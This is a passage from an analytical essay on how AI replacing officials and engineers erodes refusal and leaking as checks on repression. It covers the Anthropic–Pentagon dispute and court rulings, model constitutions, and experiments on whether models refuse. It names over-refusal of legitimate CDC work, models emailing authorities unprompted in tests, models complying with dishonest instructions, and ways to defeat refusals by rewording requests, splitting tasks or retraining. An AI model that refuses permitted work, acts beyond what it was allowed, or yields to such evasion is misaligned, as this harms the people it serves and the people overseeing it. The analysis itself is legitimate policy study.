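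Prosecutors in Shanghai already work under a similar check. Ryan and colleagues describe an AI system that reviews evidence and recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, he must explain why and send an approval form to a superior. This may expose bribery and careless work as well as quiet leniency. But AI can also weaken officials' discretion this way without replacing any of them.

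Unreliable AI also gives a reluctant engineer a new excuse. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", meaning poor work mass-produced by AI. An engineer who wants a register to fail could accept bad code from an AI agent and later blame the agent. This excuse will get weaker as the systems improve.

When a programmer quits, her employer loses less than it used to, because an AI agent can read the code she leaves behind and explain how it works. The employer still loses whatever she knew that nobody wrote down. The most damaging departures may now be those of the few people who can build or adapt the AI systems.

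### How fewer insiders mean fewer leaks

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a chance *p* of leaking it, and each decides independently. With *n* insiders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a project with 200 insiders has about an 87 per cent chance of leaking. Automating 190 of their jobs would leave ten insiders and cut that chance to about 10 per cent.

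The result depends on who the remaining ten are. If the government keeps only its most loyal people, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks falls to 2 per cent. But people in a small group may also know more and find it harder to tell themselves that someone else is responsible. If this raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the overall chance would be about 40 per cent, which is still less than half the original risk.

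Insiders' decisions to leak are not really independent, because they react to the same facts. Suppose nine projects in ten trouble nobody, while in the tenth each insider has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent. With 200 insiders, the troubling project is almost certain to leak, so the average chance of a leak across all projects is about 10 per cent. With ten insiders, it is 6.5 per cent. That reduction now looks small, but for the project that most deserves exposure, the chance has fallen from near certainty to about 65 per cent.

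With fewer insiders, the sources for the Dragonfly and Unit 8200 stories would also have been easier to identify, which might have deterred some of them. Researchers at Forethought make a related point about weapons research, where a project without human workers would have no one to blow the whistle. The loss of leaks is more concerning than the loss of open refusal, because leaks worked more often.

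### New dependence on chips and models

A government that replaces its programmers with AI depends instead on whoever supplies the chips and models. If it rents a model over the internet, the supplier can cut it off in a day, as OpenAI did to the accounts it banned. Few workforces could all stop at once so easily. The government might therefore replace a weak check by many employees with a stronger one by a single company.

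But it can reduce this dependence by running a model on its own computers. The code in the "Peer Review" case most often named a small version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Meta could not have switched off a downloaded copy. Baidu also offers a version of its censorship software that customers can install on their own servers. A downloaded model gradually falls behind newer ones, but many routine monitoring tasks do not need the newest model.

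Chips are harder to copy than software, and a state that cannot make them must find a willing seller. China increasingly has its own chips. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, advertised for a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto servers with Huawei chips. A smaller government, such as Myanmar's, would depend much more on foreign suppliers, but chips it has already bought keep working for years after a seller withdraws.

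Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company can build in a hidden loyalty to itself. The same policy would make any one supplier's refusal less effective. The Pentagon already has enough suppliers for its classified networks that it could probably do without any one of them.

### Machine records and tools for dissidents

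AI systems can leave fuller records than spoken orders like Carmille's. Baidu says its review platform logs every decision along with the rule that applied, and Tencent's system keeps detailed audit records. A court could later use such logs to establish what officials ordered and when.

Chat logs have already exposed one campaign. The Chinese law enforcement official in OpenAI's February 2026 case used ChatGPT "like a diary" to record efforts to intimidate dissidents abroad, according to Lyngaas's *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*. In one of these efforts, operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials. No employee had to leak anything, because the official had typed the information into a foreign company's system. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic uncovered a suspected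 Chinese intelligence operation that had misused Claude. A more careful official would use a model on a government server, where only the government could read or delete the logs. The government could also use those logs to identify which of its own staff had hesitated.

Dissidents can use AI as well. A model small enough to run on an official's computer will also run on a dissident's, and it could help them translate documents, write software to get around blocks or reword a banned text faster than censors can learn the new versions. In the 2026 campaign, Beijing's regulators told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, so rewording evidently still causes censors trouble. But no model can give dissidents access to the government's data, such as the transport bookings and police files that the proposed Uyghur warning system would have drawn on.

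## Could AI systems or their makers refuse instead?

If AI takes over work that reluctant engineers once did, developers could try to train it to be reluctant too. Anthropic and OpenAI have published instructions for their models to refuse to help with some abuses of power. In 2026 Anthropic itself refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, and within about seven months the Pentagon had replaced those models.

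### Training models to refuse

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and values it wants them to have. Its case for refusal closely resembles Gene Sharp's theory. Askell and colleagues write that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many human hands", including those of soldiers, officials and employees. Replacing these people with AI might remove a check, and they want Claude's refusals to play a similar role.

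Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares it to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and says it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether anyone can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, calls the constitution's treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

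Anthropic allows Claude only one of the four forms of non-cooperation, open refusal. Claude may decline a task as a "conscientious objector", but it must not sabotage the task, secretly hold back effort or try to escape its developer's control. For now it should also avoid reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Askell and colleagues do not think its judgement is good enough. Models can attempt leaks. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes tests in which a model told to take initiative emailed journalists and police about its users' crimes.

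These restrictions are sensible, since a model that deceives its users for good reasons may also deceive them for bad ones. But a model that followed them could not have done what Carmille or the sources for the Dragonfly and Unit 8200 stories did. In the historical cases, open refusal alone had a worse record than leaks.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "persecution or mass surveillance", along with genocide and torture, among the severe harms that its models should never facilitate. OpenAI also tells its models not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the document to OpenAI's view that a few people should not control AI.

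Neither company has to keep these rules. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a training tool that creates no legal liability, so Anthropic could rewrite it. The constitution also covers only general-use Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, and the US military used a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov.

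### Would it be enough for AI to obey the law?

Other researchers want AI to follow the law instead of a company's values. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) assesses a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the person giving the orders. They call agents that would break the law for their masters "AI henchmen". Their argument starts from the law on human agents, such as employees and lawyers. A clerk whose boss tells him to forge a document has his own duty to obey the law, and a court can punish him if he complies. An AI agent has no such reason to refuse unless its developers supply one.

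*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns against waiting for a solution. It quotes an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them credibly safe, and notes that the prediction did not come true.

An advantage of this approach is that legislators write the law in public, so a company does not impose its own morality on a government. Its weakness is that much repression is legal. Vichy's law of June 1941 required Jews to declare themselves, South Africa's pass laws required Black adults to carry passbooks, and Congress lifted the confidentiality of the American census in 1942. A law-following system in Carmille's place would probably have punched the cards. It would have been more useful in Bergen, where the tax law supported Trætteberg's position.

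Anthropic's test of legitimacy covers more cases than a test of legality but requires more judgement. Reasonable people can usually agree on whether a parliament passed a particular emergency decree, but they disagree about whether the decree is legitimate.

### Experiments on whether models refuse

The best-known experiment comparing people's and language models' willingness to refuse concerns cheating for money. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more for higher die rolls and wrote instructions to an agent, either another person or a language model, who reported the rolls for them. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, such as reporting only fives and sixes, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and models 93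 per cent. In a second task, declaring income for tax, human agents complied 26 per cent of the time and models 61 per cent.

Adding a warning to the instructions made the models comply less, especially if it named the forbidden act, but usually did not stop them completely. An office that wants a dishonest result would leave the warning out.

The people giving the orders were also less honest when they used a machine. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported their own rolls, but fewer than one in five were when they could instead set the machine a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit. A minister who tells an AI system to maximise arrests might likewise never have to say what that involves.

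Reporting false die rolls differs from repression in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Developers put much more effort into training models to refuse notorious abuses than petty cheating, so models may refuse to help with persecution more often. But the participants' dishonest requests were explicit, whereas a ministry can ask for a program that matches two lists of names without mentioning arrests, so models may refuse less often. The human agents also had little to lose by refusing. Nobody in Nöll's company volunteered to shoot, yet a platoon shot when ordered to, so the experiment may overstate how willing people would be to refuse at work. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also more than two years old.

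Requests from real users provide evidence closer to repression, but not under controlled conditions. In October 2025, the Chinese law enforcement official whose ChatGPT use OpenAI exposed in February 2026 asked for a plan to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister. The model refused, according to Lyngaas's report, but similar attacks on her appeared online late that month. Other users whom OpenAI banned had gotten ChatGPT to debug monitoring software. A harmful purpose is probably much harder for a model to detect in a request to fix code than in a request to plan a smear campaign.

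Models sometimes refuse legitimate work too. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. A government with a bad purpose could ask a supplier for the same kind of help.

### How refusal by a model differs from a strike

Staff decide individually whether to refuse, so where programmers are plentiful, stopping a project can take thousands of refusals. Copies of an AI model share the same training and tend to answer the same request in the same way. If a ministry relies on one model for all the work, a trained tendency to refuse could stop the project. Unlike staff, the copies would not need to organise, and they have no families for the police to threaten.

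The ministry can recover just as quickly by switching to another model. If it can buy from eight suppliers, and each independently has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all eight refuse is (1/2)^8, or about 0.4 per cent. Real suppliers' decisions are not independent, though. A law could make all eight refuse, or seven might agree after seeing the government punish the eighth.

The ministry can also reword its request and ask the same model again. If the model refuses 99 per cent of reworded requests, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that it complies at least once. Making the same request to 300 engineers would carry a high risk of a leak. A large project needs more than one compliant answer, but officials can divide the work into small tasks that each look harmless, much as the Stasi split up tasks among its staff. Anyone who has a copy of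 the model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

A model's refusal is therefore most effective against a government that depends heavily on its only supplier and cannot retrain the model. Few governments that can afford alternatives would accept that position for long.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Developers can also refuse by limiting what customers may do with their models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

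The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought existing law had not anticipated how much AI could do with information about Americans. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave.

The Pentagon's spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to allow. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it.

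Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

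These measures went much further than cancelling a contract. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its revenue that year by several billion dollars. Polaroid risked less than $5 million in annual sales when it left South Africa.

Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits by technical means. It could not see the military's requests, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on the military's systems. Like Microsoft before the leak about Unit 8200, it would have needed an insider to tell it that a customer had broken the rules.

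### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin cited the email as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She set aside the designation under the older of the two laws and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats that freedom as the central point of the ruling.

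On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic replied that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. One of them, Neomi Rao, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

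If this reading stands, a developer could be deemed a security risk under the law for training its models to decline certain lawful requests. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

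On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, the case was still open and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

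### What the company's refusal achieved

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. In September, Michael said the move off Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military had switched Maven to other models months earlier, and he said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

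*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying that the change had no operational impact. Sankar and Michael both had reasons to play down any harm. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from the military's general AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

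Nobody outside the government can tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance, because the Pentagon denies that it planned any. The refusal did force the military to spend months replacing a supplier. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, so the next company to refuse will probably have less influence.

Anthropic kept some leverage because one of its products was hard to replace. In April it announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and the court order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that month. White House officials talked with Amodei about working together while the government was still defending its measures against his company. Anthropic still did not regain its two limits.

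### Dissent by staff at AI companies

The people who train models and write their rules could refuse to remove a safeguard, or tell outsiders that the company had removed one. Some have already objected to military work. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI over its Pentagon contract, saying the company had not adequately reviewed safeguards on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons before signing. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which is listed in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI's models replaced Claude despite these objections.

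On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Korbak's account that managers objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

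The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and the dispute was not about repression. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information. But if employees believe that speaking to an outside evaluator could get them fired, fewer will do it, whatever OpenAI intended. This would weaken the check outsiders depend on most, because only insiders can see how a company trains its models and which requests it has agreed to.

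### The danger of AI that overrides governments

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, which he said belonged to the president and the American people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a narrower argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of a vital system keeps control over how that system is lawfully used.

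Critics with no sympathy for Hegseth have also questioned AI companies' authority. An essay in Lawfare asks what entitles Anthropic to write a "constitution". A political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern, while Anthropic wrote this one mainly for Claude to read.

The objection is strongest against a model that acts on its own judgement. Elected governments do many things that some citizens consider unjust, and a model that secretly corrupted police files in response would let its trainers override the voters. The model might also be wrong. Because every copy would make the same mistake, a widely used model could misjudge thousands of cases before anyone noticed, compared with the one file that Carmille could misjudge.

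A model that openly declines a task is much less threatening, provided the government can turn to somebody else. An army can usually manage without its conscientious objectors. But if one company's model ran the tax office, the courts and the police, an open refusal could paralyse the state, and the company could extract concessions by threatening to retrain the model. The lack of a substitute would make refusal effective against a tyrant, but it would also make the supplier dangerous to a legitimate government. Buying from several suppliers reduces that danger but makes refusal a weaker check on a tyrant.

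### Legal limits, audits and human approval

Some checks do not depend on the judgement of a model or its maker.

| Measure | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on use | A rule that binds every supplier and that courts can enforce | The government changes the law or interprets it loosely |
| Independent audits | Outsiders who can see what officials asked AI to do | Auditors have no access to secret systems, or answer to the minister |
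| Required human approval | Several people who can still say no | The government appoints loyal people or gives them too little time |

If Congress banned the two uses, the Pentagon could not get around the ban by changing suppliers, as it did with Anthropic's refusal, and no company would need a veto. A ban would also resolve Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives. But someone would still have to find out when officials broke the law, and Anthropic's case shows that the supplier will not be the one to do so on classified systems.

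Auditors could examine the logs instead. If they had a legal right to inspect records, they would not have to wait for a leak, as Google's privacy team did over Dragonfly. They would need to report to a court or parliament, since a minister who ordered the abuse would have no reason to publish their findings. They would also need a way to check that nobody had deleted entries.

Requiring human approval is the most direct replacement for the reluctant official, but its value depends on how independent the approvers are. If three people must all sign an abusive order, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49 per cent. If one minister picks all three and they think alike, that chance may be little higher than 20 per cent. Approvers also need time. An official who must review 400 proposed arrests in an eight-hour day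 has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to read a name and the software's recommendation.

The three measures work better together. Approvers who know that an auditor will read the file have more reason to examine it, and a clear law gives them grounds to refuse and some protection if they do. But all three measures need courts or legislatures that the government does not control. The measures also have to be in place before a government wants to abuse its AI systems, because afterwards it may be able to repeal the law, dismiss the auditors and choose the approvers.
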